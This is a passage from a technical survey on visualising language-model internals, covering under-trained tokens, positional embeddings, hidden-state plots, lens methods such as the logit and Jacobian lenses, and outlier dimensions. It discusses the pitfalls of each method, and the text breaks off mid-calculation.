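Developers often train the tokeniser and the model on different data, so a string that is common in the tokeniser's data can become a token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in a range of open models. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a notorious example from GPT-2's vocabulary. In StarCoder2, a coding model with public training data, they traced several long tokens to a single document that repeated a run-together "Lorem ipsum" text. Other rarely trained tokens are left over from building longer ones, such as " TheNitrome" from " TheNitromeFan".

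Rarely trained rows look different in tied and untied models. In an untied model, an input row receives updates from the text only when its token occurs. Otherwise it stays near its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a training method that steadily reduces the weights. A very short row is therefore suspicious. In a tied model, every training step also updates the rows of tokens that don't occur, because the model has to learn not to predict them. This pushes the unused rows in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average some rows that are known to be unused to get a reference vector u, and then compute each row's cosine distance from it:

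distance = 1 − cos(Eᵢ, u)

Here Eᵢ is the row of token i, and a small distance suggests that the token is poorly trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes such tokens as geometrically isolated. This fits if "isolated" means far from well-trained tokens, since the unused rows lie close to one another.

Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. In the open model OLMo v1.7, this confirmed 175 tokens, and testing the whole vocabulary confirmed only 16 more. OLMo's row lengths also correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, and not only among the rarest tokens. Rare tokens have short rows in OLMo, but in GPT-2 common tokens tend to have shorter rows. The length test didn't work on an earlier version of OLMo, which used no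 weight decay.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The results support the view that a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's is a major cause. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo v1.7, which used almost the same tokeniser but different training data, had 178.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) reports much higher rates for newer models: 11.9% of the vocabulary for Qwen3.8-27B, 13.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 13.8% for Gemma-4-31B. Its definition is broader because it includes any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or measure in characters. A token can fail these tests even if its row is well trained. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 have the same vocabulary, but 17.2% of tokens fail in the 8B model and 12.4% in the 70B model.

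Tang and colleagues also replaced failing tokens with sequences of other tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85% of the failures without changing the models' weights. In one example, a model treated "fortawesome" as a fort-building game when the name was a single token, but identified it as the icon library when the name was split into smaller tokens. Smaller tokens also make spelling easier, so the 85% doesn't measure how many embedding rows were badly trained.

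The embedding table is well suited to checking a new tokeniser. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two small LLaMA models with different tokenisers for Indian languages, and added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data. It then looked for real tokens whose rows were close to the average dummy row. The tokeniser that used multi-word tokens for the last 10% of its vocabulary had far fewer real tokens close to that average than the one that used only subwords.

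Some vocabulary problems can be found without the embedding vectors. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined tokens with more than two Chinese characters. In the vocabulary that GPT-4o uses, 46.6% of these tokens were anomalous or related to topics such as online gambling and adult content, compared with 1% in Qwen's. Land and Bartolo recommend using the tokeniser alone to decode every vocabulary item to text, then re-encoding it to see whether the same token comes back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this check, so ordinary text could never produce them.

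### GPT-2's table of positions

GPT-2 has a second table that we can plot in full, with 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one row per position. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that in the smallest GPT-2, three principal components account for about 90% of the variance. In these three dimensions, the positions form a helix, roughly of the form

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

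where t is the position, r the radius, ω the angle per token and c the rise per token. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted have a clear helix, and the exception, GPT-2 XL, has a faint one. Yedidia left out position 0, which is always an outlier, and found that the last position is one too. In OpenAI's versions, the first 100 or so positions also stray from the helix.

One reader of Yedidia's post suggested that a helix helps attention to look back a fixed number of tokens, because going back N places from any position rotates the vector by ωN and lowers it by cN. A straight line would also make the change the same from every position, but another reader proposed that the model curls the line up to keep the vectors short. Gibson (2025) found that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions, which is consistent with this proposal. Yedidia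 considers the shape unexplained.

BERT's position vectors form an almost unbroken chain from 1 to 510 in the t-SNE plot in *Visualizing BERT*. But we can't tell from a t-SNE plot whether these vectors also form a helix.

Models with rotary positions, such as LLaMA, have no position table to plot because they rotate queries and keys instead of adding a stored vector for each position. Any positional pattern has to be found in the hidden states, where it is mixed with the effects of the text. Ning and colleagues saw such a pattern in LLaMA but could not determine whether the rotary method had caused it.

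### What the vocabulary view hides

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same five tokens and therefore look up the same five rows. The same is true of any text. If a document consists of tokens t₁, …, t_T and E is the embedding table, the document's vectors are E[t₁], …, E[t_T]. Reordering the tokens reorders this list but leaves the collection unchanged, so every scatter plot and every average of it stays the same too. We could shuffle all 2,000 tokens of a document and get an identical picture. The view therefore contains no context from the document at any distance, whether from the previous word or from a sentence 1,900 tokens away. (Moving whole sentences may alter a few tokens at the joins, because spaces and capitals affect tokenisation.)

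In GPT-2, adding the position vectors makes the two dog sentences distinguishable, because "dog" is the second token in one and the fifth in the other. But each sum still depends only on one token and its position, so it contains no information about who bit whom.

Context influences the rows during training, but only as an average over all the texts in which a token occurred. *Visualizing BERT* illustrates what this averaging hides with the word "values", which has a single dot in the vocabulary plot. The article then runs 15,000 sentences containing the word through BERT and applies t-SNE to the final-layer vectors at that word. In the resulting plot, the verb has its own cluster, the senses "moral principles" and "scientific quantities" lie in different areas, and the phrase "production values" forms a small separate group.

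Running a token through the model alone produces hidden states that differ from the token's row in the embedding table. Ning and colleagues did this for every item in the vocabularies of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Attention gives the only token a weight of 1 and adds a transformed version of its own vector, and the feed-forward layers then make further changes. The token also occupies the first position, where hidden states are often unusually long, so these vectors aren't typical of the token elsewhere in a text.

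Robinson and colleagues warn of a similar confusion with software that offers "embeddings". Many such interfaces return a vector for a whole sequence, taken from inside the transformer. If someone submits the word "apple", they get a vector for a one-word text, so a plot of such vectors does not show the embedding table.

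## Hidden states: following tokens through the layers

A vocabulary plot has one dot for "values", whatever text the word appears in. A hidden-state plot can have a dot for every occurrence of the word at every layer, so it can show how context changes a token's representation. There are too many of these vectors to plot them all, so whoever draws the plot has to choose a layer, a point within the layer, a set of positions and what to average, and each choice can change what the plot seems to show.

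### Choosing what to plot

The choice of layer matters because the role of a token's vector changes across layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes early states as close to the input token, while the model converts final states directly into scores for the next token. The same tokens may therefore group by spelling in an early layer and by likely continuation in the last.

Within a layer, we can record a component's output before or after the model adds it to the residual stream. Ning and colleagues call these "pre-add" and "post-add" states. Suppose the stream at one position has length 100 and the feed-forward layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the addition is

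100 / √(100² + 5²) = 0.9988

so the post-add dot barely moves. A plot of the pre-add vector shows the direction of the contribution clearly, but nothing about what was already in the stream. Post-add states are the better choice for studying what a position contains, and pre-add states for studying what a component contributes.

We should leave out padding, which fills short texts up to a fixed length, and also the first position if its vector is long enough to dominate the plot. If a word consists of several tokens, we have to pick one token's vector or average them. In a causal model, only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole word.

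Averaging has the largest effect. Let h(s, t, ℓ) be the state in passage s at position t after layer ℓ. The average over S passages is

h̄(t, ℓ) = (1/S) Σₛ h(s, t, ℓ)

Averaging hidden states across passages keeps whatever depends on position or layer and reduces whatever differs between passages. Suppose position contributes a variance of 1 and wording contributes 25. In the individual states, position accounts for 1/26 of the variance, or about 4%. Averaging over 64 unrelated passages divides the variance from wording by 64, to 0.39, so position now accounts for 1/1.39, or 72%. A positional pattern that stands out in an averaged plot may therefore make little difference to any single token.

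Averaging over positions instead removes the positional pattern and keeps differences between whole passages, such as their topic or style. Either average hides how one earlier sentence affected one later token.

### One word in many sentences

One basic design keeps the word and layer fixed and varies the sentence. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that finds 1,000 sentences containing a given word in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. It runs each sentence through the smaller version of BERT, takes the word's state from a layer that the user chooses, and plots the vectors with UMAP. The plot for "die" has three distinct clusters, each for a different meaning. Within one cluster, the position of the dots roughly tracks the number of people dying.

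UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so Coenen and colleagues also tested the original vectors. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which words are labelled with their senses, and averaged the vectors for each of 33,362 senses. They then assigned each word in a separate test set to the sense with the nearest average, or to its most common sense if the word was not in the training data. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1. ELMo, an older recurrent model, scored 70.1, and always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8.

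BERT's vectors contain information about word senses, and accuracy rose with every layer. But using them improves on a method that ignores context by only 6.3 points, so the clean separation in the "die" plot is a poor guide to how well BERT separates senses in general.

Their tests with fewer dimensions also give reason for caution about two-dimensional plots. A random projection of the final-layer vectors to 128 dimensions scored 69.6, but a random projection to 16 scored 61.0, which is worse than ignoring context. Even a projection trained to separate senses scored only 65.3 with 16 dimensions. A word with three very different meanings is easier to separate, and such words also make good illustrations.

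To check that context itself moves the vectors, Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses. One pair was "He thereupon went to London and spent the winter talking to men of wealth" and "He went prone on his stomach, the better to pursue his examination." For each occurrence they computed

ratio = cos(word, average of its own sense) / cos(word, average of the other sense)

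A ratio below 1 means the word's vector is closer to the wrong sense. They then joined the two sentences with "and" and ran them through BERT again. In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of words closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Joining a random sentence did not change the ratios, so the extra length alone can't explain the change. They concluded that tokens absorb meaning from all their neighbours, even those in an unrelated clause. A dot between two sense clusters may therefore belong to a word whose sense is clear in its sentence but whose vector has picked up the other meaning from nearby text.

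Clusters can also form around phrases. *LayerFlow* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing projections across layers, includes a case study of the word "cell" in BERT, where it can mean a phone, a biological cell or a prison cell. In the early layers, UMAP separated the phone sense but put the other two so close together that a clustering algorithm merged them. PCA also separated the phone sense, and in some layers its second axis separated biological cells from prison cells. PCA tended to split the senses into smaller groups that shared a phrase, such as "of cell block". We could tell a sense cluster from a phrase cluster by comparing sentences that use the same sense with different neighbouring words.

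### One text at every layer

The other basic design fixes the text and varies the layer. In 2020 this was the approach of van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, a tool that plots every token of a question and its accompanying text after each layer of BERT. They used three models, each trained further on a different question-answering dataset:

- SQuAD has 100,000 questions in natural language.
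- bAbI consists of 20 artificial toy tasks with simple patterns.
- HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require several steps of inference. It needed the 24-layer BERT, while the other two used the 12-layer version.

The tool reduces the vectors with PCA and colours each token by whether it belongs to the question, a supporting fact, the predicted answer or the remaining text. A slider moves through the layers. Van Aken and colleagues describe four phases, which they saw on all three datasets:

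1. In the first layers, tokens cluster by topic, much as they would in a plot of fixed word vectors.
2. In the middle layers, the parts of a name come together, and entities move close to their attributes in the text.
3. In the third quarter, the question's tokens join those of the supporting facts.
4. In the last layers, these clusters dissolve and the answer separates from everything else.

The fourth phase is unsurprising. These models pick an answer by scoring each token's final vector with a single feed-forward layer, so training pushes the answer's vectors away from the others. The third phase is more interesting because the output step doesn't require the question's vectors to lie near those of its supporting facts.

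Van Aken and colleagues also describe what the plots look like when the model is wrong. When the wrong answer was of the right type, the model had often matched the question with the wrong supporting fact in the third phase. When the answer was completely wrong, the tokens often stayed in their topic clusters or formed a shapeless cloud at every layer. These patterns are useful leads for debugging, but *VisBERT* does not report how often each one occurs or how well it predicts an error.

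The tool fits a separate PCA for each text and layer, so a dot that moves with the slider doesn't show how its vector moved. BERT is also limited to 512 tokens, so the plots provide no information about longer texts.

To draw a token's path properly, we fit one PCA to the states from all the layers and join the points h₀, h₁, …, h_L for that token. The path will usually look orderly, but that may mean very little. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector of the same length in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions these additions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the k-th principal component of the resulting path keeps about

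6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first two components therefore keep 61% and 15%. The coordinates on them follow cos(πℓ/L) and cos(2πℓ/L), which trace a smooth arch. A random process thus produces a tidy curve and a two-axis plot that keeps 76% of the variance. A sensible control is to replace each layer's update with a random vector of the same length and plot that path next to the real one. Only the differences between them need explaining.

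### Whole passages in GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues combined many texts, positions and layers in one study. They took passages from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, and used the longest input each model accepts. GPT-2 received 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMA received 64 passages of 2,048 tokens. They recorded six vectors per layer at each position, four pre-add and two post-add.

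Their description of GPT-2 is inconsistent. They name GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but number its layers from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12. They define layers 2 to 8 as "intermediate", which would be the middle of the small model but within the first quarter of the large one. Their LLaMA results don't have this problem. They number those layers from 0 to 31 and count 6 to 27 as intermediate, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

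#### Vector lengths

To study the very long vectors at the first position, Ning and colleagues gave each model every token in its vocabulary as a single-token input. LLaMA normally receives a special token at the start of a text, but the great majority of ordinary tokens also got very long vectors when they came first. The vectors become long after a few layers and shrink again near the last layers. They found this intriguing in LLaMA because its rotary method encodes only relative positions, and they suspect the model has learned a complicated way to detect the first position. The causal mask may help, since the first token, unlike later ones, can attend only to itself.

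At other positions, the vectors grow gradually from layer to layer, jump in length in the last layer and shrink after the final normalisation. To stop the late layers from dominating the shared PCA, Ning and colleagues scaled every state to length one. They also usually left out the first position. In the resulting plots, the states progress clearly from layer to layer in both models, although the random path above would also show a steady progression.

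They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. The first axis may then largely reflect the average direction of all the vectors, so its share of the total cannot be compared with the share of variance in ordinary PCA.

#### Attention and feed-forward outputs

Their main finding is that, in the intermediate layers of both models, the pre-add outputs of attention occupy one region of the plot and those of the feed-forward layers another. As far as Ning and colleagues know, nobody had documented this separation before. It appeared in PCA plots of averages over passages, with and without scaling to length one. It also appeared in UMAP plots of individual states, so averaging did not create it.

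However, the plots don't show why the two sets of outputs separate. If each component adds a similar vector at every position, regardless of the text, the outputs will separate even if their text-dependent parts overlap completely. Subtracting each component's average output at each layer and plotting again would test this.

For UMAP, they used cosine distance, fitting the layout to 100,000 randomly chosen states and then placing a different 500,000 in it. The separation appeared every time they repeated the process. In some LLaMA runs, however, a few distant outliers compressed all the other points into a small part of the plot. Of the six runs shown, three have no outliers, two have moderate ones and one has severe ones.

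Their investigation of one such run is a good example of how to follow up a strange dot. Vectors of almost no length could point anywhere, but the shortest had length 0.87 and the median was 5.73, so that was not the cause. They examined 15 of the 64 passages and found outliers in two:

- In one passage, a single state out of 90,068 was an outlier. It was the feed-forward output in layer 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes", a recipe heading.
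- In the other, there were 137, all from attention in layer 19. Of these, 134 were at vertical bars and three at another formatting token. Other occurrences of the same tokens were normal.

The outliers from the two passages nearly overlapped in the plot, yet the full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 states produced extreme outliers nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings did not remove them. The separation between components is therefore much better supported than the position of any isolated group.

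#### Patterns of position

For their position plots, Ning and colleagues averaged the post-add states over passages and intermediate layers to get one vector per position. They reduced these to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, the helix from the position table is still clearly visible. In LLaMA, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappears in the later components.

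They could not determine whether the tail comes from rotary encoding, from attention averaging over more and more tokens, or from both. Attention averaging could produce it because LLaMA's special first token is the same in every passage, so averaging over passages does not remove its contribution. If attention were spread evenly, this token would have a weight of 10% at position 10, 1% at position 100 and 0.1% at position 1,000, so the average state would change quickly at first and then hardly at all. Comparing LLaMA with a causal model that has no rotary encoding would help separate the two explanations.

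Either way, averaging has removed nearly everything specific to a passage, including anything a token gained from distant text, so the dense cloud doesn't mean that tokens 500 and 2,000 contain the same information.

### Turning states into words

A scatter plot shows which states are close together but not what they contain. An alternative is to convert each state into scores for vocabulary items and print the top item in a grid, with one column per position and one row per layer. The scores use all the coordinates, so this avoids the distortion caused by flattening the states to two dimensions.

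The simplest method, the logit lens, dates from 2020. A causal model normally turns its final state into predictions by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary item. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier state:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

In effect, the logit lens skips the remaining layers. *U-Space* (2026) explains that it treats them as the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. This works if a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the lens's readings are biased towards some tokens, unreliable in early layers and useless for some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

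*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) attributes part of the problem to drift, meaning that the model may represent the same feature differently in different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix Aₗ and a trained vector bₗ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. It shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer, but matching the final prediction is a questionable goal for studying the steps before it.

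Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, even if it was not about to do so. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to a state would affect the model's final states at the same position t and at later positions t′:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

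The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the average change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and 1,000 texts to find effects that hold in general, and then compute

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The top words are those that the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

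The texts used to fit the lens are only 128 tokens long, so the matrix reflects effects on positions at most 127 tokens ahead. A state that mainly affects positions thousands of tokens later could be harder to read. We can still apply the lens to states from longer texts, but its accuracy there needs a separate test.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top word across a range of layers, although the sentence has nothing to do with fruit. In the last layers, the top word became "edly", the next token. Their viewer lets users pick a word such as "orange" and colours every cell of the grid by that word's rank, which is often easier to interpret than a grid of top words.

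Another prompt required the model to work out a planet and then its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from early on and mostly missed "Mars", as we would expect from a method trained to match the final answer.

| Method | What it does to the state first | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
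|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | no fitting | noisy in early layers |
| Tuned lens | Aₗhₗ + bₗ | training on the final prediction | tends to skip intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | Jₗhₗ | averaging derivatives over texts | poor predictor of the next token |

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The researchers also exchanged one concept for another inside the model by swapping the state's components along the two concepts' lens directions. The model's answer changed to match more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two lenses. This is stronger evidence than a plausible word in a cell because it shows that the model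 uses the direction.

The intermediate concepts in their prompts were all single tokens, which suits these methods. There is less independent evidence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared how many suppressed tokens the Jacobian and logit lenses found in Minerva-7B. The Jacobian lens found more at every depth, such as 25 to 21 in the later middle layers. But the two methods differed on only four cases in the overall test. All four favoured the Jacobian lens, which was not statistically significant (p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125).

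### What word labels miss

Every state has a top word, however low its score, so a grid also needs to show scores or ranks. Gurnee and colleagues report that some cells remain unreadable even in the layers where the lens works best, and they don't know whether those cells contain noise or concepts that the lens can't decode.

The words that the Jacobian lens lists for a hidden state leave out most of its content. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states as positively weighted sums of a few Jacobian lens directions, typically no more than 25. These sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could. Much of the remainder seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, which a list of words doesn't show.

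A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on a model's output. In another experiment, they split the model's representations of concepts into a part that the lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they used it to replace the item that the model had been told to think of, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size. A PCA plot favours directions of high variance, so it could easily leave out the part that most affects what the model reports.

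The labels also have to be single tokens. In one transcript about blackmail, the top readings included "black" but not "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including some with several tokens. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before it, averaged the model's states at the end of those passages and compared that average with the one for other words. The template lens recovered "blackmail" but, like the tuned lens, sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

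The lens also gives only a list of words without grammar, so it can't show how the model relates the concepts. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one cell might mean that a spider has eight legs or that there are eight spiders.

Another limitation is that the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. These early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain concepts in a form that the lens can't read. *U-Space* avoids the problem by reading every model at two-thirds of its depth, for example at layer 40 of 60. A fixed depth makes results easier to compare and prevents researchers from picking the layer that gives the best results, though it may miss a concept that appears only in a few other layers.

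Finally, a word label doesn't show where the information came from. If a cell is labelled "orange", the source could be an instruction ten or 10,000 tokens earlier, or the model could have inferred the concept from several passages. To find the source, we have to change the earlier text and see whether the state changes.

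## Comparing hidden states: context-dependence and outlier dimensions

To judge how much earlier text has changed a word's hidden state, we need to compare the word's similarity across texts with a baseline, such as the average similarity between random words in the same layer. Suppose a word's states in two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If random words in that layer have an average similarity of 0.99, the word's two states are further apart than those of unrelated words are on average, even though 0.95 is close to 1. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives this example. The baseline is needed because hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. This is called anisotropy.

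### Three measures of context-dependence

Take a word w that occurs in n sentences, and let hᵢ be its state in sentence i at some layer. The word's self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), for j ≠ i

A value of 1 means context has no effect on the direction of the word's vector, and lower values mean a larger effect.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence with each other. If h₁, …, hₙ are now the states of its n words and h̄ is their average, then

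IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(h̄, hᵢ)

If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, context moves the vectors of all the words in a sentence towards one point. If both are low, each word's vector is specific to its context but still distinct from its neighbours' vectors.

The last measure, maximum explainable variance, asks how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's states. Put the states into a matrix, one per row, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, from largest to smallest. Then

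MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh computes a baseline for each measure at every layer and subtracts it from the measure's value. For the two similarities, the baseline is the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts. For MEV, it is the same ratio computed for a matrix of random words. In the opening example, the adjusted self-similarity is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04.

### Results for ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

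Ethayarajh applied the measures to ELMo, which has two recurrent layers, and to 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. The sentences came from the SemEval tasks on textual similarity, which use the same words in many contexts. "Dog", for instance, appears in one sentence about a panda dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh excluded words with fewer than five contexts.

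All three models were anisotropic in every layer above the input. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so states seem to become more specific to their context in deeper layers.

Function words had some of the most variable vectors. In ELMo, "and", "of", "the" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its ambiguity does. Widely scattered dots for one word are therefore poor evidence that it has several senses.

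Words in the same sentence grew more similar with depth in ELMo. In BERT, they mostly grew less similar but remained more similar than random words, and in GPT-2 they were no more similar than random words. However, the random-word baseline is too low because it compares words in pairs, whereas IntraSim compares each word with the average of all the words in its sentence, including itself. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have a pairwise cosine of 0, but each has a cosine of 1/√10 = 0.32 with their average. This may partly explain why Ethayarajh reports adjusted scores above 0.20 for nearly all layers of ELMo and BERT.

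Ethayarajh's best-known result is that, after adjustment, a fixed vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's states in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Before adjustment, the figure is also below 5% for ELMo and BERT, but about 30% for most layers of GPT-2.

These figures don't fit the formula. In ELMo's input layer, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so σ₁ is the only nonzero singular value and MEV should be 1. The calculation probably subtracted each word's average state first, as standard PCA does. If so, the result shows that a word's states vary in many directions around their average. It doesn't show that the average, which is itself a fixed vector, summarises them poorly.

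Ethayarajh also takes the 5% as evidence that the models don't simply assign each word one of a few sense vectors. This is compatible with the sense clusters that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT, because states can vary a great deal within a sense and still lie closest to the right sense average. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) reports that assigning each word to the nearest sense vector, built from transformer states, can outperform systems trained specifically to tell senses apart.

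### A few coordinates behind the similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, argue that anisotropy comes from a handful of coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so we can work out how much each one contributes:

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, testing BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. They then removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

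| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without top 1 | Variation explained without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, the largest coordinate contributed only 3%.

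A small example shows how one coordinate can do this. Take two vectors with 768 coordinates. Both have a 60 in the same place, and their other 767 coordinates are unrelated values of +1 or −1. The product of the 60s is 3,600, the remaining products roughly cancel, and each vector has a squared length of 3,600 + 767 = 4,367. The cosine is therefore

3,600 / 4,367 ≈ 0.82

Without the shared coordinate, the cosine of the unrelated vectors is about 0, give or take 0.04. If the vectors are related and agree on nine-tenths of the other coordinates, their cosine is 0.80 without the outlier and 0.96 with it. The outlier therefore narrows the range of cosines from 0–0.80 to 0.82–0.96.

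If the outlier has the same value in every vector, the pairs are already ranked correctly, and subtracting a baseline of 0.82 returns unrelated pairs to zero. But if the outlier is 60 in one vector of the related pair and 20 in the other, that pair's cosine drops to 0.80, below the unrelated pair's 0.82. Subtracting a baseline can't correct this order, because it lowers every cosine by the same amount. This is the main weakness of Ethayarajh's adjustment. The table suggests that it matters in practice, because a single coordinate largely determines which pairs look similar in BERT's layer 11.

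Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity. The average cosine of random pairs was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Self-similarity was high in all layers, even in GPT-2, where a word's occurrences had seemed no more alike than random tokens when measured with the full vectors. Context still changes the states, but the extreme context-dependence of the last layers comes largely from a few dimensions.

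Euclidean distance has the same problem. In XLNet's last layers, distances computed without the single most variable coordinate explained almost none of the variation in the full distances.

### Do outlier dimensions matter to the model?

Timkey and van Schijndel found that outlier dimensions had far less influence on a model's predictions than on the cosine, so the model's use of them does not justify a similarity that reflects only them. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did.

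Results differ for newer models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if, for at least half of the inputs, its value is among the most extreme 1% in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38. Setting all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-token prediction accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Gemma 9B and OPT 13B, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

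In most of these models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 12 outlier dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the model predicted just 150 different tokens, mainly common ones such as "in" and "and". The most prominent axis in a plot of last-layer states may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model's predictions are skewed towards common words.

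The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and Macocco and colleagues removed the coordinates together rather than one by one. But we can't assume that an outlier dimension is noise. Most of the last-layer outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list made for one layer doesn't carry over to another.

### Massive activations at the first position

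An outlier dimension is large for most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single very large value at one coordinate of one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Neither coordinate was among the model's ten outlier dimensions.

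These values explain the very long vectors that Ning and colleagues saw at the first position. The values are nearly the same for every text, so they carry almost no information about it, but the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their average values did not change accuracy.

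We can estimate what one such token does to a PCA plot. Assume that a text has 2,000 tokens, that the first has values of 2,622 and −1,547 in the two coordinates, and that all other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is consistent with a median size of 0.2. The first token's squared length is about

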